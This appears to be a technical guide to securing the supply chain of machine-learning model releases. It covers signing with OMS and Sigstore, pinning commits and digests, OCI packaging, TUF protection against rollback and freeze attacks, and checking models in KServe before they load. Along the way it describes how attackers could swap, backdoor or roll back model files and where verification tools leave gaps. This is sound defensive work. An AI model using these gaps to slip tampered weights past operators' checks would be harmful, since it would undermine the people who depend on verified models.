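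A log also limits the damage from a compromised signer. Suppose a thief copies a bare key in March and the developer notices in June. The thief can put any date on a signature, so nobody can tell the developer's old signatures from forged ones, and the developer has to re-sign every release with a new key. With keyless signing, the log's timestamps show which signatures were made before the break-in.

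The same public record can reveal more than a company wants. A Rekor entry doesn't contain the weights, but it permanently links the signature to an email address or workflow name, and its date may show that an unannounced model exists. A company can use a shared mailbox to hide employees' names, or a private log or an ordinary certificate to keep the signing out of public view.

The log also doesn't record how the files were distributed. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a package uploaded to two registries has identical signatures in both, so a user can't tell from the signature which registry supplied it. This helps most model users, because they can download the files from any mirror, but a company that wants its staff to use only an approved internal registry needs another check.

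### Adoption

NVIDIA has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A "Signed" badge marks these models on the website. To verify a model, the user downloads it with its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs the model-signing tool. NVIDIA also advises users to check the tool's digest, since a fake tool could approve any model.

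NVIDIA's instructions fetch the certificate from the NGC service, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. An operator should get the certificate once, confirm it through another route and keep it for later checks. The badge also appears on NVIDIA's copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, but the signature cannot show that those files match Meta's.

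IBM publishes a verification command for its Granite models and labels the feature experimental. The user first has to download the weights through Git LFS, an extension that keeps large files outside the main repository. Otherwise the folder contains small placeholder files, which have different digests. The command, `model_signing verify sigstore`, checks the current folder against the signature file, model.sig. It accepts only a signature from someone who logged in as Granite.Preview@ibm.com through IBM's own identity service.

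The command ignores `.git` and `.gitattributes`, which hold the repository's history and settings and don't affect the model. The tool would skip both by default. IBM tells users to check that they haven't added, removed or modified anything else. This is a good pattern to copy, except that the text mentions version 1.0.1 of the tool while the installation command specifies 1.1.1, which came out on October 10, 2025.

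Google has done less with Kaggle, its platform for sharing data and models. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write OMS, said in 2025 that Google was "prototyping" the format there. Hugging Face had no feature for signing uploaded models when ralphbean wrote, although the OMS project planned to approach the company about one. Developers can still upload a model.sig with their other files.

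Nobody appears to have published a 2026 count of signed models on public hubs. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites 2023 work that found a low signing rate on Hugging Face, but that work predates OMS. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) says that producers do sign models, with NVIDIA as its example, but that checking signatures on the way to the server is still manual. Even an accurate count of signatures would therefore overstate how many users benefit from them.

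### Who should sign, and when

CoSAI wants everyone who produces a model to sign it, including those who fine-tune, distil or quantize someone else's. The producer should sign as early as possible, ideally when training ends, and at the latest when the files enter a hub. A second signature at publication is also worthwhile, but it shouldn't be the only one, because an insider could alter the model before publication and the signature would cover the altered files. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, so protection before that point depends on internal controls rather than the public signature.

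The hub should check signatures between upload and download, and can reject a release with a broken signature or with files missing from the manifest. If the hub converts the model to another format, it becomes a producer and should sign the result. The user should check the signature right after download and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory. OpenSSF adds a check when a team uses the model as the starting point for another.

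CoSAI also says the user should first decide whether the signer is acceptable under company policy, then check the files. The policy may add conditions unrelated to the signature, such as a ban on pickle files.

Ralphbean follows one model through a company under this scheme. The producer signs the model and may attach a provenance record. The company's security team checks these and adds its own signature, the internal registry adds another, and a quality team attaches signed test results. A production server accepts the model only if it finds signatures from both the security and quality teams. Each party vouches only for its own work, and each test result stays tied to the root hash of the tested model.

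Ralphbean suggests storing all these signatures in a single file, to which each party appends a line. If the producer's manifest includes some of the attestations as ordinary files, the company can't remove any of those attestations without invalidating the producer's signature.

Some of CoSAI's claims about signing are too strong. It says that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, which is true only for users who verify the signature and specify which signer they expect. It also says that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability. The paper gives no legal argument for this, and a signature could also prove who released a harmful model.

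### How signing goes wrong

Signing only the weights leaves a release open to the attack by Arif and colleagues, which exploits unsigned wrapper code and metadata. An operator who needs a different template should first verify the developer's release, then make the change and sign the new set of files in their own name. The developer's signature will correctly fail to match the edited folder.

Accepting any valid signature is worse, because it defeats the purpose of signing. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest maker of quantized copies can sign a backdoored file just as validly as an honest one. The tool does not choose which signer to trust, so the user has to supply an identity, a key or a certificate. A script that reads the identity from the downloaded bundle and passes it to the tool would meet this requirement but accept any signer.

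Ignored paths leave files outside the signature's protection, which is easy to miss. Since version 1.1.0, the signature records which files the signer left out, and the verifier can skip them automatically. An attacker can't edit that list without invalidating the signature, but a signer who carelessly excluded tokenizer_config.json would leave that file unprotected for every user. Operators should read the list before they accept a new publisher.

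The option `--ignore_unsigned_files` is riskier still because it makes the tool accept files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This is convenient when a security team has added its own attestations, but an attacker could add a second prompt template, and some loaders would use it instead of the signed one. Naming the extra files individually is safer.

Signing does not protect a release if the pipeline signs whatever reaches it. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders inserted their code during the build and the company's normal process signed the result. CoSAI cites this attack as an example of long-term keys leaking, but short-lived certificates would not have helped. LiteLLM's leaked passwords are a better argument for such certificates. To guard against a hijacked build, the developer can move signing to a separate machine that first checks the signature from the end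 of training and refuses files that have changed since. An intruder would then have to compromise both machines, or get in before training ends.

The verifier can also be wrong. Before version 1.0.1, the command-line tool could report success and return a success exit code even when verification had failed. An automated pipeline would then have accepted altered models without warning. Teams that automate the check should test it on a deliberately altered release after every update and confirm that it rejects the release.

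## Store and distribute the release

Users usually download a signed release from a model hub, a company registry or a storage bucket. The operator's server requests the model by name. If someone can attach that name to other files, the server may load a model the operator never tested, and those files may still have a valid signature.

### Names that can move

On Hugging Face, each model is a Git repository, a folder with a full history of its changes. Git gives every saved change, or commit, a 40-character identifier computed from the contents. Branches and tags are readable labels for commits, and the owner can move them. By default, `hf download` fetches the latest commit on the `main` branch, according to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*. The `--revision` option accepts a branch, a tag or a commit identifier, but only the identifier always refers to the same content.

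| Store | Name that someone can re-point | Reference fixed by content |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | `main`, or a tag such as `v1.0.0` | The commit identifier, such as `bbc77c81…` |
| OCI registry | `models/qwen2.5-0.5b:v1` | `models/qwen2.5-0.5b@sha256:` followed by 64 characters |
| Storage bucket | `s3://models/llama/current/` | None in the path, so the operator must record a digest separately |

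Tags are easy to trust by mistake because they look like version numbers. Bandit, a security scanner for Python code, has a check, *B615*, that treats a download of `v1.0.0` as unsafe, just like one of `main`. NVIDIA enforces pinning in NeMo Retriever, its document search library. The code in *Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry* looks up each model in a table of approved commits and by default stops with an error if the model has no entry.

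Pinning also helps when the branch moves partway through a download, which could happen with a release of thirty weight files because it takes a while to download. The Transformers library looks up the exact commit behind a branch name, but a user in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* found that later downloads still seemed to use the original name. Passing the commit identifier from the start avoids this problem.

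A commit identifier is still weaker than a signed manifest. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* explains that downloaded files are named on disk by digest, using SHA-256 for large files and the older SHA-1 for small files tracked directly by Git, which usually include config.json. Researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest in 2017, so a malicious author could in principle prepare two versions of a small file and swap them. The names also come from the hub, so they don't show that anyone hashed the local copy. The command `hf cache verify` does hash the local copy, but it compares the result with checksums from the hub, so it can catch a disk error but not a compromised hub.

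### How a model becomes an OCI artifact

The Open Container Initiative (OCI) sets the standards for container images and for the registries that store them. Registries can hold other content too, in packages called OCI artifacts. Harbor, an open-source registry, gives an example with a small Qwen model in Harbor's *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads*. The packaging works as follows:

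1. The developer writes a Modelfile, which states which files contain weights, configuration, code and so on.
2. The `modctl build` command turns the files into layers, the units that a registry stores, and computes a digest for each. The weight layer's digest begins 3f907c1a.
3. The tool writes a config file of 301 bytes with the model's architecture, family and format.
4. It lists the config file and all the layers in a manifest, with the type, size and digest of each.
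5. The SHA-256 digest of the manifest identifies the whole artifact.

The conference presentation *ModelPack* shows a model repository in which each file has its own layer. If the developer edits only the prompt template, the template's layer and the manifest get new digests. The digests of the weight layers stay the same, so a server that already has those layers needs to fetch only a few kilobytes.

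Open Container Initiative's *OCI Distribution Spec* allows a client to request a manifest by tag or by digest. With a digest, the client hashes the manifest and compares the result with the requested digest, then checks each layer against the digest listed in the manifest. Open Container Initiative's *OCI Content Descriptors* recommends checking the size before the digest. With a tag, the client has no digest to check the manifest against. OpenShift, Red Hat's Kubernetes platform, describes this gap in CRI-O, the program that runs its containers. CRI-O always checks the layers against the manifest, but checks the manifest itself only if the request contains a digest or the operator also verifies a signature.

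The drawback of pinning is that updates are no longer automatic. Gardener's *Content Trust*, written for users of a Kubernetes management tool, recommends treating every newer image as a new deployment. This suits models well because it gives the operator an obvious time to repeat the tests.

Software can interpret a document in different ways even when its digest is unchanged. Rapid7's *Rocky Linux CVE-2021-41190* (2021) describes such a flaw in the early OCI rules. A document could contain the fields of both a manifest and an index, which is a list of manifests. Clients relied on a header from the registry to tell which it was, so a changed header could make a client interpret the same document differently. The rules now require the header to match a type stated inside the document.

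The artifact's digest also differs from the root hash in an OMS signature, because the two cover different lists. An operator can still link them by comparing the digests of individual files. A layer of the "raw" type contains the file unchanged, so its digest should equal the file's SHA-256 digest in the OMS manifest. If the layer is an archive, its digest also covers details such as timestamps, so packing the same files twice can produce different digests. Some packing tools avoid this by sorting the entries and setting every timestamp to zero.

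### ModelPack and KitOps

ModelPack and KitOps both support storing models in OCI registries. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025), which hosts ModelPack, describes it as a vendor-neutral specification for packaging, distributing and running models. KitOps, by contrast, is a program that packs a model with its datasets, code and settings into an artifact called a ModelKit.

| Question | ModelPack | KitOps |
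|---|---|---|
| What does it sign? | Nothing, since it only defines a format; a separate tool can sign the artifact | Nothing itself; the user signs the ModelKit with Cosign, Sigstore's tool for OCI artifacts |
| What happens on download? | The client decides; the OCI rules recommend checking each size and digest | `kit pull` and `kit unpack` compare the SHA-256 digest of every layer with the manifest |
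| What does it assume about the registry? | Nothing beyond the OCI rules, which recommend checks on content from untrusted sources | The registry and the connection are trustworthy |
| Who keeps a history of signatures? | Other tools | Other tools, such as Rekor and the registry |

The digest check in KitOps is useful and needs no setup, but it can miss a malicious swap. The manifest comes from the registry, as the layers do, so an intruder there could replace both and every comparison would succeed. The documentation therefore overstates the check when it claims to ensure that users get what the publisher originally pushed, without malicious swaps, although the same page states that users must trust their registry. A signature check, or a manifest digest obtained elsewhere, removes most of the dependence on the registry.

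The signing example on the page also has a gap, because it signs and verifies a tag, `signed-kit:2.0.0`. If the tag moves after `cosign verify` and before `kit unpack`, the operator unpacks something that Cosign never checked. The operator can close this gap by looking up the tag's digest once and using it in both commands. KitOps also relies on each team's pipeline to reject unsigned ModelKits, so a pipeline without such a rule will accept them.

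ModelPack has a narrower scope. Its specification, CNCF's *model-spec*, treats model files as opaque binaries, so a valid ModelPack artifact can contain a pickle file with malicious code or a tokenizer from another model.

CNCF's *Advancing AI model interoperability with Docker and ModelPack* (2026) compares the type labels in Docker's own packaging format with those in ModelPack. Docker can now run ModelPack artifacts without converting them. Repackaging a model changes its manifest, so a Cosign signature on the old artifact doesn't apply to the new one. An OMS signature covers the model's files and stays valid after repackaging as long as the user unpacks the same files. A developer whose users work with several formats should therefore sign with OMS first and treat the Cosign signature as an addition.

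### Old releases with valid signatures

Suppose a developer finds a dangerous fault in version 3 of a model and publishes versions 4 and 5. The signature on version 3 is still valid, so an attacker who controls a mirror can carry out a rollback attack by offering version 3 to a server that has already seen version 5. The attacker can also keep offering version 3 to a server that already runs it, so the operator never learns of the fix. The Update Framework's *Security* calls this an indefinite freeze attack.

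A signature can't stop either attack because it only establishes who signed the files, not what the same person signed later. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* adds that an attacker who controls storage could substitute a different model from the same signer. It proposes that operators require a particular signer, model name and, where possible, version, but it leaves freshness as an open question.

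Pinning a digest prevents rollback because an older version has a different digest. But an operator who pins a digest and never looks for updates will miss new releases, much like the victim of a freeze attack. Operators therefore also need a trustworthy way to learn which digest is current.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for secure software updates. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF works with any type of file, so a model developer could use it for every weight file or just for the small signed manifest of each release.

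TUF divides the signing between four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What its signed file contains | Where the keys belong | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for every role, and how many must sign | Offline | Continued use of stolen keys |
| Targets | The size and digest of each released file | Offline | Altered or substituted files |
| Snapshot | The version number of each targets file | Offline | Lists from different dates mixed together |
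| Timestamp | The version of the latest snapshot file, and its digest | Online, for automatic signing | Old information presented as current |

Each of these files has a version number and an expiry date. The client starts with a root file that came with the software. It looks for newer root files, then fetches the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order, and finally the model. At each stage it checks the signatures and rejects any file that has expired or has a lower version number than the last one it accepted. It also compares each file with the one before it, so the timestamp file determines which snapshot is acceptable, and the snapshot determines which targets file is.

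A role can require several signatures, so one stolen key isn't enough to sign for it. To replace root keys, the developer signs the new root file with both the old keys and the new ones. If root file 1 requires two signatures and root file 2 requires three, root file 2 needs at least two signatures from the old set and three from the new. A client that has missed several changes downloads every root file in between and checks each against the one before it. If thieves get enough root keys to meet the requirement, the developer can't safely replace the keys this way and has to send out new ones by another route.

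The targets role can also give a team authority over part of the catalogue. A speech team's keys might be valid only for files under `speech/`, so their theft wouldn't endanger the language models. To withdraw a faulty release, the developer signs a new targets file without it. OMS has no equivalent. Clients that fetch the new targets file can no longer download the release through TUF, but copies already in use keep running until somebody removes them.

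### Version 3 offered when version 5 is current

The numbers in this example are made up. A developer signs a new timestamp file every day, and each is valid for seven days. Snapshot and targets files are valid for 90 days. Today's files are timestamp 140, snapshot 5 and targets 5. An attacker has a mirror with a complete copy from 60 days ago: timestamp 80, snapshot 3, targets 3 and version 3 of the model. Snapshot 3 and targets 3 are valid for another 20 days.

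One server last updated yesterday, so it remembers timestamp 139 and snapshot 5. Another is newly installed and has only the root file.

| What the mirror offers | Server that knows version 5 | New server |
|---|---|---|
| The complete old copy | Rejects it, because 80 is lower than 139 | Rejects it, because timestamp 80 expired 53 days ago |
| Today's timestamp with snapshot 3 | Rejects the snapshot, which doesn't match the timestamp | Rejects it for the same reason |
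| Today's signed lists with version 3's model files | Rejects the files, because their digests are wrong | Rejects them for the same reason |
| A forged timestamp 141 that names snapshot 3, signed with a stolen timestamp key | Rejects it, because 3 is lower than 5 | Accepts version 3 for up to 20 more days |
| Only version 5, after version 6 is out | Keeps version 5 and reports a possible freeze within seven days | Installs version 5 and gives the same warning |

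A new server is easier to deceive because it has no record of earlier versions. It would accept a genuine old copy if the timestamp were less than seven days old. A shorter validity period narrows that window, but the developer must then keep the signing service running without interruption. If the service stops for longer than the validity period, every client rejects new updates, though models already loaded keep working.

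Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this regular re-signing by far the most controversial part of TUF and describes the threat it addresses as pretty narrow. The threat does seem narrow for an operator who pins a digest and reviews each update by hand, and a dependable security notice from the developer may be enough. Re-signing is more useful to a company whose servers update automatically, because nobody would notice if the updates stopped.

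Client software can also perform the checks incorrectly. Cybersecurity Help's *Vulnerability identifier* reports that a TUF client written in Go did not check properly for rollback in roles other than root, so an attacker could force older versions onto it. A team can catch such errors by saving an old set of TUF files and offering it to a test server after each software update. VMware describes another case to test, in which the server's stored timestamp file has expired. Under the specification, the server should still use that file's version number to detect a rollback.

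### Mirrors and TLS

Clients that check signatures and digests need very little trust in a mirror. TUF is designed for the possibility that an attacker controls one. At worst, that attacker can block updates when clients can't reach an uncompromised mirror. A Red Hat bug report likewise recommends that the company's update service treat the hosting registry as potentially vulnerable, reject objects that don't match their digests, and take the version number from inside the release instead of from the tag.

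Mirrors more often fail by leaving something out. Registries usually store signatures and attestations as separate objects attached to an artifact, so a script that copies only the model may leave them behind. Verification can also fail because of the tool. Verity, a supplier of container images, warns in *Trust and Verification* that Cosign 2.6.1 fails to verify its signatures because the storage format has changed. An operator could easily mistake that error for a missing signature.

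TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, protects the connection between two machines. It stops someone on the network from reading or changing files in transit, and a certificate shows which server is at the other end. It also hides access tokens and the model's name, which The Update Framework doesn't try to conceal.

TLS protects files only while they are in transit. If an intruder has replaced a weight file on a mirror, TLS delivers the replacement as if it were the original. A release that passes through a hub, a mirror and a company registry needs a new TLS connection for each transfer, and TLS can't detect changes made to the files in storage between transfers. A server's TLS key also has to stay online, where it is easier to steal than an offline signing key. TUF's designers therefore made the framework secure without TLS, but it also works with TLS, and operators should use both.

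### Networks without internet access

Some companies and governments run models on networks with no internet connection. Staff carry the files in on a drive or send them through a one-way link, and the machines inside can't look up anything that was left behind. A complete transfer contains:

- every file in the release, or the whole OCI artifact, fetched by digest
- the signed manifest and any attestations
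- a verification program that can read those signatures
- the current TUF files, including every root file since the last transfer
- a dated list of withdrawn digests and signers.

The trusted keys or certificates should arrive separately the first time, so that nobody can replace them along with the model. A connected machine should verify the release before the transfer, and a machine inside the isolated network should verify it again afterwards. The second check also catches copying errors.

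Isolated clusters can verify keyless signatures offline if staff keep the network's copy of Sigstore's public keys current. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* expects these clusters to use signatures based on keys or certificates instead, because it considers keyless verification dependent on public services, but that restriction is unnecessary. A company with its own certificate authority will probably still find certificates easier to maintain.

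Expiry dates are harder to handle, because if staff bring in updates once a month, a timestamp file that is valid for seven days will have expired for most of that month. Turning off the expiry check would remove the protection against freezing, so the company can instead run its own TUF repository inside the network, with its own root keys, and sign a fresh timestamp there every day. Servers can then detect an old copy on an internal mirror. The internal timestamp only confirms the latest release that the company has imported, so somebody outside the network still has to watch for newer ones. The servers also need accurate clocks, because a server whose clock is months behind will accept expired files.

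Withdrawals should reach servers without waiting for the next model. A new targets file or list of blocked digests is tiny compared with 140 GB of weights, so the company can carry it in more often than new models, and within a day in an emergency. It should also set a maximum age for the list and stop new deployments when the list is older than that. Otherwise, if a server has received no withdrawals for six months, the company can't tell whether it missed some or there were none.

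## Verify the release before it loads

A signature or a pinned digest protects a server only if some program checks it before the model loads and keeps the server from starting if the check fails. Many companies run their models on Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across a group of machines called a cluster. To run a program, a team submits a specification for a pod, one or more containers that run together on one machine (a node). A check can run when the cluster accepts the specification, or later, when the model's files arrive on the node.

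### Admission and the data path

During the acceptance step, which Kubernetes calls admission, a policy program can read the specification and then approve, edit or reject it. This works well for container images because the specification names each image and can include its digest. Once the policy program has confirmed that the right team signed that digest, the node's container runtime (the program that fetches and starts containers) downloads the image and rejects it if its digest doesn't match. The signature check therefore covers the files even though it ran before they were downloaded.

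Models are often loaded another way. KServe, an open-source platform for serving models on Kubernetes, can load them from cloud storage, a web address or Hugging Face. It adds an init container called the storage initializer, which downloads the model into a folder that the pod's containers share. Init containers have to finish before the pod's main containers start. The specification contains the model's address, but the download starts only after admission ends, so the policy program has no files to hash.

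A policy program could look up the address itself. Suppose it checks at 10:00 which commit `main` points to on the hub and finds a valid signature for that commit, but the pod then waits until 10:20 for a free GPU. If someone moves `main` to another commit at 10:10, the initializer downloads files that nobody has checked. Writing the commit identifier into the specification helps, but some program still has to compare the downloaded files with an expected digest. Georgii Kliukovkin, an independent researcher who contributes to KServe, concludes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026) that only a component on the data path, the route the files take to the server, can close this gap.

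### Four routes to a KServe server

| Route | Address begins with | What downloads the model | Node keeps a copy | Can an admission check cover the files? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelcar | `oci://` | Container runtime | Yes | Yes, if the address includes a digest |
| Image volume | `oci+native://` | Container runtime | Yes | Yes, if the address includes a digest |
| Registry download | `oci+fetch://` | Storage initializer | No | No |
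| Storage or hub download | `s3://`, `gs://` or `hf://` | Storage initializer | No | No |

A modelcar is a container image with the model inside. KServe runs it as an extra container beside the server, and the server reads the model from the modelcar's files. An image volume needs no extra container because Kubernetes mounts the image's contents as a read-only folder.

An admission check can't cover a model loaded through the `oci+fetch://` route, because the initializer downloads the package after admission. The package can be identical to the one in the first two routes, so keeping a model in an OCI registry isn't enough.

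Image volumes also need a digest in the address. *KEP-4639*, the Kubernetes design proposal for image volumes, includes the case of a user who wants a restarted pod to pick up whatever a moving tag such as `latest` now points to. That may be convenient for a shared settings file, but if a model's tag had moved, a restart would replace the tested release.

Older clusters can't use image volumes. Kubernetes turned the feature on by default in version 1.35 and declared it stable in 1.36. Kliukovkin gives 2.1 as the minimum version of the containerd runtime, but says that mounting a subfolder of an image requires 2.2. KServe mounts the subfolder `models`, so it appears to need 2.2.

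KServe has merged the code for `oci+native://`. The code for `oci+fetch://`, pull request #5739, was still under review in July 2026.

### How long delivery takes

Kliukovkin timed every route except `oci+fetch://` on one AWS machine with 8 virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to 125 MiB per second. The registry and MinIO, an object store used in place of S3, ran on the same machine, so the timings don't include internet delays.

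The test packages were 2, 14 and 140 GB, the sizes of models with 1, 7 and 70 billion 16-bit weights. Each was a tiny working model padded with random data. The table shows the median time to the first prediction over ten runs, or five at 140 GB.

| Route | State of the node | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | No copy | 38.6 s | 443.4 s | 4,585.5 s |
| Image volume | Image cached | 11.5 s | 11.4 s | 11.7 s |
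| Modelcar | No copy | 59.6 s | 363.3 s | 4,603.0 s |
| Modelcar | Image cached | 15.4 s | 15.2 s | 15.8 s |
| S3 download | First start | 39.6 s | 137.8 s | 2,318.8 s |
| S3 download | Later start | 30.0 s | 128.4 s | 2,441.6 s |

With a cached image, adding another 140 GB replica (a copy of the server) took 11.7 seconds, compared with 2,441.6 seconds, or about 41 minutes, to download the files again. The first pull of the image took about twice as long as a plain download, because containerd writes the package to disk and then unpacks it elsewhere on the same disk.

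At 140 GB, an image volume makes up for its slow first pull at the second start on the same node. Kliukovkin recommends images wherever a node will run more than one replica, but his 14 GB figures don't support this, because at that size the volume needs three further starts to make up the time. He notes that the object store could keep the 14 GB files in memory, which made the S3 route look faster.

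The 11.7 seconds also leave out most of the work of starting a language model. The server loaded only the tiny model and never read the random data, whereas a real server would have to read all 140 GB of weights. At the test disk's top speed, that takes about 18 minutes on any route. Adding 18 minutes to both figures cuts the advantage of a cached image from about 208 times to about 3 times, though a faster disk would restore some of it.

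Disk speed probably explains the first-start times too. The object store and the pod appear to have shared one disk, so a plain download had to read 140 GB and write 140 GB. That would take about 36 minutes at full speed, and the measured time was 39 minutes. An image pull reads and writes everything twice, and it took roughly twice as long. The ratio could be quite different with storage on another machine.

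The results were consistent from run to run except on the S3 route at 140 GB, where the middle half of the results spanned 14% of the median for first starts and 35% for later ones. The initializer also ran out of memory at this size until Kliukovkin raised its limit fourfold. Each S3 replica needed 140 GB of temporary disk space, while replicas on the image routes could share the node's cached copy.

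He did not test KServe's model cache, which can download models to selected nodes in advance. KServe introduced the cache in version 0.14 (KServe, *Announcing*, 2024) and added a cache for individual namespaces, which separate teams' work within a cluster, in version 0.18 (Spolti, *Announcing KServe v0.18*, 2026). The cache could remove much of the S3 route's disadvantage, but an operator would then need to check the files as they enter it.

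Kliukovkin discloses an interest in the outcome, since he wrote the code for `oci+native://` and `oci+fetch://` and the proposal for checking models that the next sections describe. He also published the raw data and test programs, so others can repeat the measurements.

### Hash during the download

The same study measured the cost of computing SHA-256 digests on the S3 route.

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
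|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 s (+7.0%) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, too little to distinguish from random variation. The download ran at about 63 MB per second, and one processor core can hash much faster than that. Hashing 140 GB of files after the download was slow because they didn't fit in memory and the machine had to read them all from disk again.

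The result supports hashing during the download, but the "under 0.1%" figure applies to a slow download. On a server that receives several gigabytes per second, hashing on one core could become the bottleneck, and the initializer would have to hash several files at once. The measurements also exclude the signature check. Kliukovkin expects its overhead not to depend on the model's size, but he hasn't measured it.

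If the files are hashed during the download, they are already on disk when the result arrives. The server must not open them before then, and an init container ensures this by finishing before the server starts. The init container should also treat the files as plain bytes, because loading a pickle file could run an attacker's code before the check finishes.

### Admission policies for packaged models

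For modelcars and image volumes, an operator can use the policy tools that already check container images, such as Kyverno. Its image policies select images by name pattern and can require a signature. Kyverno can also replace a tag with a digest during admission, so the node downloads the checked version even if somebody moves the tag later.

These tools can miss models. Kliukovkin warns that Kyverno and Sigstore's policy-controller both need custom configuration to find the image named in an image volume. A company could therefore require signatures on "all images" and still admit an unsigned model. Models can also go unchecked because, by default, Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* checks only namespaces that an administrator has labelled for checking. Administrators can instead have it check every namespace except those labelled as exempt, which is safer because a forgotten label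 then leads to an extra check instead of a missing one.

Operators can test for both gaps by submitting a pod with an unsigned model image in each namespace. The cluster should refuse every one. SUSE shows such a refusal from Kubewarden, another policy tool, with the message "no signatures found for image".

Nodes can also enforce signature rules. In OKD, the community version of Red Hat's OpenShift, an administrator can write one policy that the system copies to every node, where the container runtime applies it. The policy should also cover image volumes, since the same runtime downloads them, but a team should test this before relying on it.

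Whoever packages the model usually signs the image, and that may not be the developer. The packaging job should therefore check the developer's OMS signature before adding its own.

### Refuse to start on any error

Kliukovkin says most KServe deployments don't package their models as images. For models that come from buckets and hubs, he has proposed a check inside the storage initializer (request for comments #5789). The proposal was under review in July 2026, so operators can't yet assume that KServe will run this check. KServe has already merged a feature that decrypts models in the initializer, so there is precedent for doing security work there.

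A full policy for a downloaded model has four parts:

| Requirement | What it rejects | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected digest, covering every file in the release | Altered, corrupted or outdated files, and names that now lead elsewhere | Use of a harmful release that the operator pinned |
| Named signer and login provider, or a specific key | Files signed by anyone else | Use of another model, or an older one, from the same signer |
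| Expected model name and version | A different model or version from the right signer | Faults in the version named |
| Refusal on any error | Missing signatures, failed lookups and crashed checks | An attacker blocking startup |

Kliukovkin calls the signature the stronger evidence of provenance because it works even when an attacker controls the storage. An expected digest also works in that case, if the operator keeps it in the pod's specification and not beside the model. The signature is more useful when a company wants to accept new releases automatically, since nobody can know their digests in advance. The signature also records who approved the files.

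The version check works only if the signer included a version in the signed statement, and not every signer does. If the version is missing, the operator should rely on the digest.

The policy must treat a missing signature as a failure. An attacker who can change the weights in a storage bucket can also delete model.sig, so a policy that checks only the signatures it finds would let the altered model through. The policy must also treat it as a failure if the check crashes or can't load its keys. Under the proposal, the initializer would report a failure in all these cases and the pod would never start serving.

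Refusing to load a model that fails verification gives an attacker a way to interrupt the service. Anyone who can write to the bucket could stop new pods from starting by changing one byte. Running servers would keep answering, but the company couldn't add replicas or replace failed ones. Kliukovkin accepts this trade-off. The added risk is limited because an attacker with that access could usually delete the model anyway. The company could recover by using a second copy kept in separately controlled storage. That copy would have the same digest, so the policy wouldn't need to change.

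The proposal also has a warn mode, which starts the pod after a failed check and records the failure in the service's status, an event and a metric. This mode gives no protection, because an altered model may answer thousands of requests before anyone reads the warning, and malicious code in a pickle file would run as soon as the server loaded it. Warn mode is useful for finding unsigned models before a company enforces the policy, but it needs an end date.

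The proposal lets each namespace have its own policy, so a company can introduce enforcement one team at a time. Only cluster administrators could change these settings, because otherwise a team could switch off the check to get a broken deployment running. Edit access to the pod's specification also needs to be limited, because anyone who can change the expected digest can approve a different model.

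A strict policy can still fail to run. While working on KServe, Kliukovkin fixed two timing faults in its automated tests that could let them run before the cluster's control software had fully started. To test the policy, a team can try to start a pod after:

- changing one character in config.json
- deleting model.sig
- signing the release with an account that isn't on the approved list
- offering last year's version with its valid signature
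- stopping the verification program partway through.

The pod should fail to start every time.

The proposal leaves several questions open. If a developer encrypts a model, the signature could cover either the encrypted or the decrypted files, and the two options give different guarantees. Kliukovkin also hasn't settled how to check that a signed release is still current, or how a restarted pod could reuse an earlier result. The proposal doesn't yet handle Hugging Face addresses that point to a moving branch very well, so operators should put a full commit identifier in the address and an expected digest in the policy.

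### The model validation operator

A separate tool from the Sigstore project already checks OMS signatures inside a cluster. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes how the model validation operator works. (In Kubernetes, an operator is a program that manages other software in the cluster.)

1. The team puts the model and its signature on a storage volume that the pod can mount.
2. It creates a ModelValidation resource, which gives the paths of both, the expected signer and the login provider.
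3. It adds a label to the pod's specification.
4. When Kubernetes receives the pod, the tool finds the label and adds an init container.
5. The init container runs the model-signing program on the files.
6. If the check passes, the server starts. If it fails, the pod doesn't start.

The tool uses admission only to add the check, which runs on the node, where it can read the files. Its weak point is that a pod without the label starts unchecked, and adding the label later has no effect until the pod is recreated. Sigstore's claim that the tool ensures "only verified models are ever executed" is therefore true only if something else ensures that every model pod has the label. A Kyverno rule that rejects model pods without it would do this.

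The tool also has no option for an expected digest, as Kliukovkin points out, so an older release from the same signer would pass. It doesn't control KServe's downloads either, so a team that uses both has to make sure the check runs after the download, or it would examine an empty folder. The tool reads files already on the volume, so it can't hash them as they arrive. For a 140 GB model on the test machine's disk, a second pass added about 20 minutes.

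Sigstore's announcement says the software is alpha and allows one ModelValidation resource per namespace. According to the project's README, a pod's label specifies which resource to use, which should allow several. The README also warns that the tool doesn't validate the resource, so a typo in it may go unnoticed until a pod fails to start. Red Hat, which donated the tool to Sigstore, still labelled it a Tech Preview in its March 2026 advisory, *RHSA-2026:4276*. That makes it reasonable for trials, but a company that uses it in production should expect changes and keep its own tests.

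### Changes between the check and the load

A check shows what the files contained when the program read them. The server reads the files again later, and someone could change them in between. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Kliukovkin's proposal narrows the gap by giving the server read-only access to the model, but another container in the same pod might still be able to write to the folder.

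Restarts create a longer gap between the check and the load. If the server crashes and Kubernetes restarts only its container, the init containers don't run again. The server then loads whatever is in the folder, perhaps weeks after the check.

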